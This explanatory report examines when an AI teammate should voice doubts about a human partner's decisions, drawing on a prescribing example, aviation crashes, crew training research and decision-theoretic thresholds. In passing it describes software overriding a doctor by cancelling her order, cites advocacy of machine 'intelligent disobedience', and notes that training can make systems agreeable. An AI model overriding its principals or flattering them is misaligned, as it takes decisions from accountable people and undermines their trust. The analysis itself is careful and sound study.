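# Should an AI Teammate Voice Reservations About a Human Partner's Decisions?

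## What does it mean for an AI teammate to voice reservations?

Human-AI teaming is the study of people and AI systems that work together on a shared task. During this work, the AI sometimes has information suggesting that its human partner is about to make a mistake. A reservation is a doubt about the partner's decision that the AI states while leaving the decision to the human. Whether AI systems should voice reservations, and how readily, is an open question in offices, cockpits and hospitals. A medical prescription is a convenient example for examining the parts of this question.

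A doctor treating a chest infection orders amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, in the hospital's prescribing software. The software finds a conflict because the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy. The doctor may have missed the entry, or she may have learned from the patient that morning that he took amoxicillin last winter with no reaction, which nobody has recorded yet. The software cannot determine which from the record alone.

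### From silence to override

The mildest response is silence. The order goes to the pharmacy as the doctor decided. The doctor, a pharmacist or a nurse can still cancel it until the patient takes the first dose, but the software has given them no reason to.

A question goes slightly further. The screen might show "Has this patient taken a penicillin before?", which draws the doctor's attention to the allergy and prompts her to supply the missing fact without expressing a view of the order. She still decides, and she can withdraw the order as easily as before. A stated reservation makes the doubt explicit, as in "The record lists a penicillin allergy, so amoxicillin may cause a reaction." The doctor can read this and carry on without another keystroke. If she leaves the order unchanged, that is a dismissal. Medical writers often call a dismissal an "override", which can be confusing because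 in discussions of autonomous machines, an override is something the machine does.

A warning that the doctor must acknowledge carries the same message but holds the order on the screen until she clicks a button or types a reason. It is still a reservation, because she makes the decision and can change it later. But responding takes her a few seconds whether or not she was right, and it leaves a record that she saw the warning, which may worry her if she thinks about who will be held responsible for a bad reaction.

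In a refusal, by contrast, the software declines to send the order itself but leaves the doctor free to telephone the pharmacy or write the prescription on paper. In an override, it acts against her decision, for example by cancelling the order or substituting a different antibiotic. She can reverse this only if she finds out in time and has the access rights to restore her order, and even then the lost hours of treatment cannot be made up. Machine dissent is the general name for behaviour by which an AI departs from its human partner's view, and it covers everything from the question to the override.

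The steps are less secure in practice than in theory. If the pharmacy accepts only electronic orders, a refusal stops the doctor as surely as an override would. People may also lack the time or attention to use their right to undo a machine's action. In *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues (2023) describe American crews who could veto the Patriot missile system's automated engagements but failed to do so, and British and American pilots died.

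Still, the most important division on the scale is between the acknowledged warning and the refusal, because up to that point the machine only advises. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) borrows a definition of advising from the psychology of teams, where it means expert support from someone who has no authority over the person advised. Most writers on the subject want the machine only to advise. In the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a US expert committee writing mainly about military AI notes general agreement that the human should be in charge, partly because people carry the legal and moral responsibility and partly because they work better when they stay engaged. But the committee also lists, among the ways of combining people with AI, a system that acts as a limiter of human performance, which has to be able to do more than advise.

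Much decision-support software works in the opposite order from the prescription case, with the machine proposing an answer first and the human checking it. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, face-recognition software at an airport checkpoint proposes "match" or "mismatch" and the security agent approves or vetoes it. When a machine voices a reservation, the human has already formed a view and may have good reasons for it that the machine lacks, so an unsound objection can lead her to abandon a correct decision that she had reached alone.

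### Doubting a judgement and refusing a request

Suppose the same doctor asks the software to draft an opioid prescription in the name of a patient who does not exist. If the software declines, it is refusing to take part in a fraud, not expressing a reservation about her clinical judgement. Because there is no patient, no medical history could change its answer. With the amoxicillin order, the doctor and the software share the goal of helping the patient recover without a reaction. The doubt is about whether this drug will achieve that, and the doctor may well know something that settles it.

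*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of how AI agents behave in teams, which tests two similar skills separately. In one set of tasks, a teammate repeatedly presses the AI to cut a corner that could cause harm, and the AI should refuse, explain the risk and offer a safe way to finish. In another, a senior colleague becomes absorbed in a minor problem as the main deadline approaches, and the AI should steer the team back to its goal and note the smaller concern for later. This second skill is close to voicing a reservation, though steering can involve more than stating a doubt. In a third set, the AI should report falsified or hidden results to the person accountable for them, which is also dissent but bypasses the partner.

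An AI refuses when it is being careful about its own conduct, and it voices a reservation when it comments on someone else's choice. The distinction doesn't depend on malice, since a colleague who wants to cut a corner may simply be in a hurry. Reservation and refusal can occur in the same episode. If a doctor orders ten times the usual dose, the AI might first voice a reservation and then, if she insists, refuse to transmit the order. Work on "intelligent disobedience" examines how far a machine may go beyond words, and *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (Mirsky, 2025) favors giving AI teammates the capacity for such disobedience.

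### Teammate or tool

This report has so far called the machine "the software," and some researchers would prefer to keep that term. Others call such a system a teammate, and they use the word fairly precisely. Narayanan and Feigh repeat an established test in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*: team members have distinct roles, hold knowledge relevant to the task, and depend on one another to reach the goal. Interdependence is the main condition that separates a teammate from a tool. The National Academies committee points out that an infantry soldier relies heavily on a helmet and a map, but they aren't members of the unit because they have neither interdependent capabilities nor a shared understanding of the mission. The committee also requires an AI teammate to have some autonomy in carrying out its part.

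Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, contrast an autopilot with an autonomous drone. A pilot sets the autopilot's heading and altitude much as one chooses a floor in a lift, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with the drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on both machines. However, the autopilot performs a rigid function that the pilot can easily check, while the drone has to respond to events that nobody specified beforehand, so the pilot must give up some control and trust it to help when needed.

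By these standards the prescribing software is a borderline teammate at best. It has a role, checking orders, and some of the relevant knowledge, but it and the doctor depend little on each other. Hughes and Habli distinguish four grades of interdependence: members may contribute separately to a common result, act one after another, exchange work back and forth in pairs, or all collaborate at once. A check that runs after the doctor has typed an order belongs to the second grade. A system that could discuss the allergy with her, look up last winter's prescription and revise its assessment would reach the third. Hughes and Habli also note that teams usually last for more than one interaction. The prescribing software meets this condition, since the doctor will see its messages again tomorrow and will remember how the earlier ones turned out.

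Commercial products now come closer to the full description. In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) name Claude Tag, Grok Bot and Slackbot as systems that companies present as proactive teammates. They studied an agent with its own account in the shared chats, documents and code of more than twenty teams at a large technology company. One of its intended functions was to flag, unprompted, when a design was drifting away from decisions the team had already made, which is a way of voicing a reservation. Even so, they describe the definition of an AI teammate as contentious, and they do not mean the word "teammate" to imply that the agent is a person.

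One complaint is that the word "team" covers too much. *Same Team Label, Different Evidence*, an audit of the field's papers from 2026, finds it applied to one person taking AI advice, a peer group with a chatbot, a classroom and even a governance process. A finding about one of these may not hold for another. Narayanan and Feigh call the word dubious because most experiments give the human and the machine the same information and the same job. They consider such a pair a group rather than a team, with little need to depend on each other. Cohen and colleagues disagree that teammates need visibly different jobs. Their test is whether the interaction produces results that nobody could divide into the human's share and the machine's.

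The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects on more practical grounds, asking whether designers can deliver what the word "teammate" implies or whether users will "be misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers "supertools" and "active appliances", names that show the human is in control. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review that takes up his case, adds that calling AI a teammate blurs responsibility and encourages designers to imitate human sociability. The National Academies committee replies that military units have long worked with dogs and other animals without mistaking them for soldiers, and that calling something a team member does not give it equal authority or responsibility. The committee thinks the word directs designers towards coordination and mutual back-up. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) goes further and says that the people who oversee an AI system should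 view it as a teammate whatever it really is.

Much of this dispute makes no difference to the doctor, who could receive the same message about penicillin from a supertool or a teammate and would have the last word either way. But the name could affect how she interprets silence. If she thinks of the software as an allergy checker, she will take silence to mean that the order passed the allergy check, but if she thinks of it as a colleague who would have spoken up, she may take silence as agreement with the whole prescription, including the dose, which the software never examined. Blaha and Morris (2023), in *Can Machine Learning be a Good Teammate?*, warn of this kind of gap between what a system can do and what its user believes it can do. The functional sense of "teammate" (a role, relevant knowledge, interdependence) is useful enough to keep, provided that nobody infers competence from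 it.

### What can come of a reservation

Once the software has stated its doubt, the result depends on whether the doctor's original order was right and whether she changed it. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, sorts its cases similarly, by the human's initial state, the decision and the quality of the outcome. A reservation can turn out in the following ways.

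| | The doctor changes the order | The doctor keeps the order |
|---|---|---|
| **The order was wrong** | The reservation leads her to reconsider an error | She dismisses a sound reservation: under-trust |
| **The order was right** | She gives up a correct decision: over-trust | She dismisses a false alarm |

A false alarm is a reservation about a decision that was right, so both cells of the lower row contain false alarms. A doctor who dismisses one loses a little time and perhaps some patience, but following one does much more harm, because the software has then caused the patient to get a second-best antibiotic. The upper left cell, where the doctor abandons a wrong drug, justifies having the software voice reservations at all, but even there she can still choose another wrong one.

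Over-trust means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-trust means disregarding it when it is right. Both words describe what a person did, whatever the motive. These errors can come from automation bias, which Cohen and colleagues define as the tendency to adopt a machine's recommendation blindly despite evidence that it is faulty, or from algorithm aversion, which leads people to avoid a machine's suggestions altogether. But a doctor who trusts the software very little may also give up a correct order because she is tired or does not want her name beside a dismissed warning.

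Precision is the share of voiced reservations that concern decisions that were in fact wrong:

precision = reservations about wrong decisions ÷ all reservations voiced

In an invented example, the software voices 100 reservations in a month, of which 20 concern wrong orders and 80 concern right ones, so its precision is 20 per cent. The doctors change 15 of the 20 wrong orders and keep the other 5, which are cases of under-trust. They also change 8 of the 80 right orders, which are cases of over-trust. Precision would still be 20 per cent if the doctors had ignored every reservation or obeyed every one, because it measures only the share of reservations that concerned wrong orders. It also leaves out the wrong orders that the software didn't flag, so a system that voiced one reservation a year, and happened to be right, would have perfect precision however many wrong orders it missed.

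All of these terms depend on the word "wrong", which is harder to apply on a ward than in a table. A patient with a genuine allergy may take amoxicillin and, by luck, come to no harm. The order was still a mistake if the standard is what a careful doctor would have prescribed with the facts available at the time. That standard seems better than judging by outcome because it does not reward luck, but applying it takes expert review, and reviewers can disagree. Outcomes help even less when the doctor accepts the AI's objection and prescribes something else, because nobody finds out whether the amoxicillin would have hurt the patient.

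## Why should a teammate speak up, and do the reasons apply to a machine?

The argument for speaking up in human teams draws heavily on aviation, where cockpit recordings let investigators hear what each crew member said in the minutes before a crash. In two accidents of the late 1970s, junior crew members had reason to doubt their captain's actions but failed to communicate their doubts effectively.

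### Two captains and their crews

On 28 December 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was nearing Portland, Oregon, when its landing gear dropped with a loud thump and the cockpit lights did not show that all the wheels had locked. The captain circled near the airport for about an hour while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a possible crash landing. The plane then ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb about six nautical miles from the airport, killing ten of the 189 people on board.

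The crew had talked about fuel several times, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979). Some 26 minutes before the crash, the first officer asked the captain what the fuel gauge showed, and the captain answered "Five", meaning 5,000 pounds. The captain then asked for landing figures that assumed another fifteen minutes in the air and three or four thousand pounds of fuel at the end. The flight engineer replied "Not enough" and warned that fifteen minutes would "really run us low on fuel here", but he then supplied figures anyway. At the manufacturer's estimated burn rate of about 220 pounds a minute, 5,000 pounds would last roughly 23 minutes, and fifteen more minutes of flight would leave about 1,700 pounds. Nobody in the cockpit did this sum aloud. The captain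 asked "Why?" when the first officer finally said that they were going to lose an engine.

The NTSB mainly blamed the captain, for not monitoring the fuel and not responding properly to his crew's remarks about it. But it also faulted the other two, who either had not grasped how serious the shortage was or had not managed to communicate it. It could not tell which, and assertiveness training helps only someone who already has a doubt to assert. The investigators described the first officer's remarks as subtle comments, and noted that he gave no direct view until an engine had stopped. They thought a captain's stature could quietly pressure a crew to conform to his way of thinking, and that he may take his first officer's inaction as a sign that he is right, so a junior who stays silent can reinforce an error.

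Twenty-one months earlier, on 27 March 1977, a KLM Boeing 747 began its take-off at Tenerife, in the Canary Islands, while a Pan American 747 was still taxiing along the same runway in low cloud. The collision killed 583 people. Shortly before it, the KLM co-pilot had raised an objection, and the captain had acted on it. According to the transcript in *Boeing 747-206B and Boeing 747-121*, an account by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the co-pilot said "Wait a minute, we don't have an ATC clearance," and the captain told him to ask for one. The tower replied with the route to fly after take-off but did not give permission to take off. The captain opened the throttles while the co-pilot was still reading the route back. The co-pilot did not object again and told the tower that they were "now at take-off".

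The flight engineer then heard the Pan American crew promise to report when they had left the runway. "Is he not clear, then?" he asked. The captain did not catch the question, so the engineer repeated it, and the captain answered with an emphatic yes. The aircraft collided about thirteen seconds later. *Secretary of Aviation Report On Tenerife Crash* (1978), by Spain's civil aviation authority, lists the captain's yes as one of four parts of the fundamental cause. Neither the first officer nor the engineer objected further, and the investigators suggested that the captain's great prestige had made it hard for them to imagine such an error. The investigators also named other factors, including a strict limit on the captain's duty hours, worsening visibility and two radio calls that partly drowned each other out.

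Writers on aviation safety call the difference in standing between a captain and a junior crew member the authority gradient. The steeper the gradient, the harder it is for the junior to question the captain and the easier it is for the captain to dismiss the question.

### How airlines taught juniors to object

United's June 1978 operations manual already required crew members who noticed a departure from safe practice to advise the captain immediately, so that he "is aware of and understands the particular situation". After the Portland crash, the NTSB called for assertiveness training for all airline cockpit and cabin crews, and for teaching captains the merits of participative management.

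Crew resource management (CRM) trains crews to use everyone and everything available to them, including each other's doubts. Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999), trace it in the United States to a 1979 NASA workshop, where researchers attributed most of the human error in air crashes to failures of communication, decision making and leadership. United began the first comprehensive American programme in 1981, borrowing from courses for corporate managers, and tried to correct both timid juniors and authoritarian captains. Some pilots dismissed such courses as "charm school". Later versions dealt more directly with flying and had crews practise together in simulators.

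One of the skills involved is graded assertiveness, which means stating a doubt more firmly each time it fails to register. Hospitals have adopted it too. In *Section 1: Overview of Mutual Support Key Concepts and Tools*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) breaks an assertive statement into steps: make an opening, state the concern, state the problem, offer a solution and reach agreement on what happens next. The insurer MedPro describes another formula, which moves from "I am concerned" through "I am uncomfortable" to "this is a safety issue". With either formula, the engineer on Flight 173 would have gone beyond "not enough" to something like "we have 23 minutes of fuel and should start the approach now".

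Under the two-challenge rule, a team member whose concern is ignored must voice it at least twice. If the outcome is still unacceptable, the team member must take stronger action, such as going to a supervisor or stopping the work. The person challenged must acknowledge the concern. According to AHRQ's *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, human-factors experts devised the rule for aviation to deal with momentary lapses by otherwise excellent decision makers. AHRQ advises reserving it for situations where someone may be at high risk of harm.

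The KLM engineer spoke twice, but he repeated himself because the captain had not understood him, and both times he asked a question. That let the captain answer based on his mistaken belief about the runway. The rule would have had the engineer take stronger action next, with about thirteen seconds left to do so.

For a machine partner, both challenges would be reservations, but stopping the work would be a refusal or an override.

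### How good is the evidence?

Accident reports are a poor guide to how often speaking up helps. Investigators know how the flight ended, and they do not study the flights on which a junior crew member raised a needless doubt or a captain rightly ignored one. AHRQ's *Tool: Advocacy and Assertion* reports that failure to speak up is frequently a primary contributor to the clinical errors in malpractice cases. This finding has the same weakness, because something had already gone wrong in those cases.

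Helmreich and colleagues argue that the accident rate cannot show the effect of crew resource management (CRM) training, because accidents are so rare and the programmes so varied that no finite period would support a strong conclusion. Researchers therefore study crews' attitudes and their behaviour in the cockpit. Observers on ordinary flights, where the crew's licences are not at stake, have found that crews change their behaviour when the training includes simulator practice and regular refreshers. In its guidance to airlines, *Crew Resource Management Training* (2004), the FAA goes further and says that trained crews work better as teams and cope better with non-routine situations. Even if the FAA is right, the training covers workload, planning and leadership as well as dissent, so nobody can say how much of the improvement comes from juniors speaking up.

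The training also has limits. Helmreich and colleagues found that pilots' acceptance of the basic ideas declined over several years, even with refresher courses, and that a small group in every airline rejected them. Exported courses often worked poorly in countries where subordinates regard questioning a superior as disrespectful. The problem also persisted in the United States. Before a 1996 crash at Houston, described by the Flight Safety Foundation, the first officer of a Continental Airlines DC-9 asked to abandon the landing, the captain refused, and the first officer did not challenge him. The NTSB then urged the FAA to have airlines promise pilots that appropriate questioning would bring no negative repercussions, and the FAA's guidance now includes that promise.

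Research outside aviation also supports speaking up. *Human-AI teaming: leveraging transactive memory and speaking up for enhanced team effectiveness* (Bienefeld, Kolbe and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies that associate people's willingness to speak up with better decisions, more learning and higher team performance. In one of them, a 2012 observational study of simulated anaesthesia, teams whose members spoke up more tended to perform better. Such associations may overstate the benefit of speaking up if skilled teams are simply more open, or understate it if teams that make many mistakes have more to speak up about.

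There is good evidence that training can change how crews behave, but weaker evidence that speaking up itself improves results. The case for speaking up rests partly on reasoning. The junior may have noticed something the senior missed, and stating a doubt usually takes only seconds, which is little next to the deaths a crash can cause. Neither reason, as stated, is specific to people, so it is tempting to extend both to machines.

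### Putting a machine in the junior's seat

People hold back for mainly social reasons. Bienefeld and colleagues list fear of embarrassment, doubt about whether what they know is valid, and worry about causing conflict or seeming a poor team player. A machine doesn't have a career to protect or need to please a captain, so by this argument it should be able to say directly what the first officer of Flight 173 only hinted at.

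A first officer's fear of looking foolish also keeps him from raising trivial doubts, so when he does object, his captain has some reason to take notice. A program that loses nothing by objecting gives the captain no such reason. Groups may have a similar problem with a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing view because somebody assigned the job. Designers can best address this by letting the system speak only when its doubt passes some threshold, and then checking how often it was right. That seems preferable to relying on an officer's fear, which in Portland held back the doubt that mattered most. But whoever trains the system can also bring back the reluctance to disagree, for example by rewarding agreeable answers.

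Even when a junior isn't afraid to speak up, the captain may not listen. The KLM engineer overcame whatever reluctance he felt, and the captain still dismissed his question. A captain might dismiss a machine even more readily, or he might defer to it too much. Helmreich and colleagues report that pilots from cultures with strong deference to authority or a strong preference for fixed rules were more likely to use cockpit automation without questioning it. Such pilots may defer to the machine as they would to a superior.

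A machine also does not tire, and its attention does not narrow under stress. This matters a good deal in both crashes. The NTSB believed the Portland crew scanned their instruments less widely as they fixated on the landing gear. Software could have divided that plane's remaining fuel by its burn rate every second to track how long it could keep flying. The Spanish investigators thought the KLM crew's preoccupation with the fog had made them less able to take in what they heard.

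However, the Portland crew did have machine warnings. The fuel gauges were accurate and within the captain's view. When 5,000 pounds remained, the fuel pump lights began to blink, and the captain remarked that this was "about right". He treated the warning as confirmation that the gauge worked. A defender of machine dissent can reply that a blinking light indicates only a quantity, whereas a reservation would connect that quantity to the captain's plan by telling him that the fuel would last 23 minutes and that he intended to stay in the air for most of them. This is a fair reply, but such a reservation requires a much more capable machine, which would need information about what the captain intended.

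Another reason for a machine to speak up is that it may make different mistakes from its partner. In an invented example, a doctor writes ten wrong prescriptions in a month, and a checking system misses one wrong prescription in five, whatever the reason for the doctor's error. About two of the ten would escape both. But if the system tends to fail on the same confusing cases as the doctor, it might miss eight of the ten, and its good average record on other prescriptions would not help. Bienefeld and colleagues expect AI systems to hold knowledge that nobody else on the team has, which would be valuable because groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. Whether a given system differs in this way needs testing. A model trained on doctors' past decisions may have learned their habits too, and one that reads the same faulty record as the doctor will share her error. Making different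 mistakes also has a drawback, since the system will raise false alarms that no human colleague would.

The most common objection to machine dissent is that the machine lacks context, as the prescribing software did with the amoxicillin order. In a nursing-home case from AHRQ, an aide objects when a colleague serves a regular meal to a resident who has just had a tooth out. The colleague points to the menu card, which lists a regular diet, but the nurse has told the aide that the resident needs soft food. A system that had only the card would have supported serving the regular meal, and might have raised a reservation about soft food.

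Juniors often lack context too, but airlines still want them to speak up, because a reservation leaves the decision with the person who has the context and may prompt her to explain what the junior is missing. A doctor who answers "he took amoxicillin last winter" has lost a few seconds. Lack of context is therefore a much stronger objection to an override than to a reservation. It still has some force against reservations when the human is tired or unsure and gives way without explaining what she knows, or when the machine raises them so often that the seconds add up.

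Another worry is that a machine has no personal stake in being right and bears no responsibility for being wrong. The flight engineer of Flight 173, who died in the crash, had every reason to be right about the fuel and would have had to explain himself if he had lived. A machine cannot lose a licence over a missed danger or feel ashamed of a false alarm. One answer is that people rightly want a smoke detector to sound, though nobody expects it to bear responsibility. If the human alone answers for the decision, that is a reason to let her make it, and perhaps also to tell her everything relevant first. The people who build and install the system can also answer for its record.

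That answer seems right but incomplete, because a reservation can also shift blame. A hospital might prefer too many warnings to too few, because each dismissed warning leaves a record against the doctor rather than the hospital. The FAA's promise of no negative repercussions protects the pilot who asks the question, but when a machine asks, the person who needs protection is the one who considers the question and reasonably says no.

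It can also be hard to judge how sure a machine is. A captain who has flown with a first officer for months knows whether "are you happy with the fuel?" is small talk or alarm. Bienefeld and colleagues observe that with an opaque system it is practically impossible to "know what the AI knows". But tone was not a reliable guide in these accidents either. The first officer at Portland sounded mild although the danger was grave, and the captain at Tenerife sounded certain although he was wrong. A machine's owners can at least count, over thousands of cases, how often its objections were sound, which no airline could do for one first officer. But that count gives only an average, and a doctor wants to know whether the objection is sound for the patient in front of her. Whether people can judge that is a question for experiments.

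Finally, a person who expects someone else to catch her errors may look for them less carefully. A nurse might catch 90 of every 100 dosing errors on her own. If a system catches half of those she misses, together they catch 95. But if she relaxes and catches only 80, the system catches 10 of the remaining 20, and the total is back to 90. If she catches fewer than 80, the two together catch fewer errors than she used to catch alone. These figures too are invented, but they illustrate how even a system that never raises a false alarm could do harm.

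People can also be tempted to rely on a human colleague's checks instead of their own, yet aviation still uses cross-checking. The FAA calls monitoring by crew members potentially the last line of defence, and airlines train both pilots in it so that neither treats the other as a substitute. The comparison supports the case for an AI teammate that speaks up only if its users get similar training. It is also imperfect, because a first officer can say that he has not checked the fuel, while a silent program gives no hint of what it left unchecked. This objection and the one about confidence seem to me the hardest for supporters to answer by argument alone, since both depend on how people behave when a machine is checking them.

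### Speaking up beside a ventilator

Bienefeld and colleagues observed some of this behaviour in a hospital simulation. They randomly assigned 180 intensive-care doctors and nurses at a Swiss teaching hospital to 45 teams of four. Each team had to diagnose and treat a mannequin simulating a heart attack, multiple injuries with a collapsed lung, or septic shock. The "AI agent" was a ventilator that continuously adapted a patient's breathing support to incoming data, and every participant had used it for at least six months.

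A trained observer coded 9,850 events from the recordings. Speaking up meant voicing information, drawn from the ventilator or a colleague, that contradicted what the team was saying or doing. Two senior doctors scored each team's clinical work against checklists of about 30 items, and the researchers split the teams at the median into 22 higher-performing and 23 lower-performing ones. They then calculated whether one behaviour directly followed another more or less often than expected by chance. In the table, a positive z-value means more often and a negative one less often. They treated values above 1.96 or below -1.96 as statistically significant.

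| Source of knowledge | Behaviour that followed | Higher-performing teams | Lower-performing teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | Speaking up | 5.09 | 0.87 |
| Ventilator | New hypothesis | 3.01 | 1.55 |
| Colleague | Speaking up | −2.06 | −1.92 |
| Colleague | New hypothesis | −2.68 | −3.03 |

In the better teams, people were especially likely to voice a doubt or propose a new explanation of the patient's condition just after consulting the ventilator, and less likely to do either after consulting a colleague. The better teams did not differ significantly from the others in how often they spoke up overall, so the result concerns what prompted people to speak up.

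The study cannot establish that consulting the machine made the teams better. More skilled clinicians may be both better at reading a ventilator and more willing to object. The researchers compared the two groups' z-values but did not report a direct test of the difference. They also split the teams at the median, which treats teams just above and just below it as different kinds of team. The participants were working on a mannequin and were being filmed.

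More important for machine dissent, all the objections came from people, who used the ventilator's data as their grounds. Bienefeld and colleagues suggest that people may find it easier to voice a doubt on a machine's behalf because they risk less embarrassment if it proves wrong, but did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a machine could help a junior speak up without itself confronting the senior. The researchers also warn that clinicians who hide behind the technology may stop voicing equally valid doubts of their own.

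## When is a reservation worth its cost?

Even an AI teammate that faces no punishment for objecting needs a way to choose which doubts to voice. Objections can prevent errors, but they also take time and can lead the human to abandon correct decisions. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on how often the AI is right when it objects, and that rate can be low even for a system that detects errors well.

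### Why a good detector can be wrong most of the time

In an invented example, doctors write 1,000 prescriptions, of which 50 are wrong. A checking system flags 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones. It therefore raises 135 reservations, of which 40 are sound and 95 are false alarms, a precision of about 30 per cent.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same answer. Let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, h the share of wrong decisions that the system questions (its hit rate) and f the share of right decisions that it questions (its false-alarm rate). Then:

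precision = e·h ÷ [e·h + (1 − e)·f] = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.095) ≈ 0.30

The system questions only one in ten correct orders, but seven in ten of its reservations are false alarms. This is because correct orders outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a tenth of the correct orders is more than all the wrong ones.

If the false-alarm rate falls to 2 per cent, the system raises 19 false alarms instead of 95, and 68 per cent of its 59 reservations are right. Improving the hit rate helps much less. If the system caught all 50 errors but still questioned 10 per cent of correct orders, only 34 per cent of its reservations would be right.

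Precision also depends on how often the human makes mistakes. If a more careful doctor made 10 errors in 1,000 orders, the original system would voice 107 reservations and be right in 8 of them, or 7 per cent. She would have good reason to rate it much lower than her colleagues do, even though the software is the same.

### The choice between speech and silence

Low precision doesn't settle the matter, because a reservation that is usually wrong may still be worth voicing if it costs little and sometimes prevents a disaster. The comparison needs five quantities:

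- p, the chance that the human is wrong
- a, the chance that a reservation corrects a wrong decision
- b, the chance that a reservation spoils a right decision
- L, the loss from an error
- c, the cost of interrupting

The AI should speak if

p·a·L > (1 − p)·b·L + c

The left side is the loss we expect the reservation to prevent, and the right side is the loss we expect it to cause, including the interruption. Suppose an error causes a loss of 100 units and an interruption a loss of 2, and a firm reservation corrects half of wrong decisions (a = 0.5) but turns a fifth of right ones into wrong ones (b = 0.2). A softer question might correct slightly fewer errors (a = 0.4) and spoil far fewer right decisions (b = 0.05). These figures are invented too.

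| | Loss prevented | Loss caused + interruption | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm reservation, p = 0.30 | 15 | 14 + 2 = 16 | Silence |
| Firm reservation, p = 0.68 | 34 | 6.4 + 2 = 8.4 | Speech |
| Softer question, p = 0.30 | 12 | 3.5 + 2 = 5.5 | Speech |
| Softer question, p = 0.68 | 27.2 | 1.6 + 2 = 3.6 | Speech |

Rearranging the rule gives the lowest probability of error at which speaking pays:

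p* = (b + c/L) ÷ (a + b)

This threshold is 31 per cent for the firm reservation and 16 per cent for the question. When p is above 60 per cent, the firm reservation is better than the question because there are few right decisions for it to overturn.

In the formula, the interruption matters less as L grows, but the threshold for the firm reservation never falls below b ÷ (a + b), or 29 per cent. The argument from aviation, that a few seconds of talk matter little compared with a crash, is therefore incomplete. High stakes justify taking up someone's time, but they do not by themselves justify an objection that often leads people to abandon correct decisions, since abandoning a correct decision is then just as disastrous as missing an error.

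The rule works best when p is estimated for each case. Thirty per cent was an average over 135 reservations, and some will have much stronger evidence than others. A system that can tell strong reservations from weak ones should voice the strong ones and drop the rest. To do this, it needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30 per cent of the orders to which it assigns a 30 per cent chance of error are wrong.

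A single L assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, which is often false. Giving penicillin to an allergic patient may kill him, while switching a patient without the allergy to another antibiotic usually does less harm. With separate losses, the rule becomes

p·a·L₁ > (1 − p)·b·L₂ + c

where L₁ is the loss if a wrong decision stands and L₂ the loss if a right one is spoiled. If L₁ is 100 and L₂ only 20, the firm reservation pays at any p above 11 per cent. If the losses are the other way round, as they might be when a false alarm delays an urgent treatment, the threshold rises to 73 per cent.

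### Where to set the threshold

A checking system might give every order a suspicion score. Wrong orders tend to score higher than right ones, but the two groups overlap, so any cut-off will miss some errors and flag some sound decisions. In signal detection theory, the result depends on how far apart the groups are and where the operator puts the cut-off. Raising the cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more errors, and lowering it does the opposite. Only a detector that separates the groups better can reduce false alarms without missing more errors.

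Reducing false alarms from 10 to 2 per cent while still catching 80 per cent of errors assumed a better detector. If the scores for correct and mistaken orders follow bell curves of equal width, the original system could reach 2 per cent false alarms by raising its cut-off, but it would then catch only 53 per cent of errors, about 26 of the 50. Of the reservations it raised, 58 per cent would concern real errors. The higher cut-off is still worthwhile for firm reservations, because over 1,000 orders it reduces losses by about 830 units, whereas the original cut-off increases them by 170.

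The speaking rule also determines the best cut-off. The AI should speak when the score is at least this many times as likely to come from a wrong order as from a right one:

[(1 − e) ÷ e] × [(b·L + c) ÷ (a·L − c)]

The first factor is large when errors are rare, and the second is large when objections do harm or seldom correct anything. For the firm reservation, the product is 19 × 22/48, or 8.7, which gives a false-alarm rate just under 2 per cent on the bell curves. For the gentler question, the product is 3.5, so the system can object more often, with about 5 per cent false alarms, and catch 68 per cent of errors.

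*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the same theory to the person receiving the advice. A hit now means taking correct advice after making a wrong decision, and a false alarm means taking wrong advice after making a right one, so the two rates correspond closely to a and b. The rates tend to rise and fall together, because someone who yields easily will correct more errors but also give up more sound decisions. To raise a without raising b, a person has to get better at telling good advice from bad.

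This matters for the softer question, because the invented figures assume that people are better at telling sound objections from mistaken ones when asked than when told. They may be, because a question directs them to their own evidence. But if gentle wording merely made people yield less to every objection, reducing a to 0.4 would reduce b only to about 0.14. At p = 0.30, the question would then prevent 12 units of loss and add nearly 12, so most of its advantage would disappear.

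### Asking before acting

In the 1990s Microsoft Research built LookOut, an addition to the Outlook email program that guessed from an open message whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), based the choice on expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

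expected utility of acting = p·u(act, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(act, not wanted)

expected utility of waiting = p·u(wait, wanted) + (1 − p)·u(wait, not wanted)

Here p is the probability, given the text of the message, that the user wants help with scheduling, and each u is the value of one outcome. The two expected utilities are straight lines in p, and LookOut should act when p is above the point where they cross. If we replace "the user wants help with scheduling" with "the doctor is wrong", and acting with voicing a reservation, the crossing point is the p* of the speaking rule.

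A third line represents asking the user. An unwanted question usually does less damage than an unwanted appointment, but when the user does want the meeting, asking is worth less than arranging it. Asking is therefore best when the probability that the user wants the meeting is in the middle range, which gives two thresholds instead of one. The invented prescription figures also give two thresholds, with silence best below 16 per cent, a question best from there up to 60 per cent, and a firm reservation best above that.

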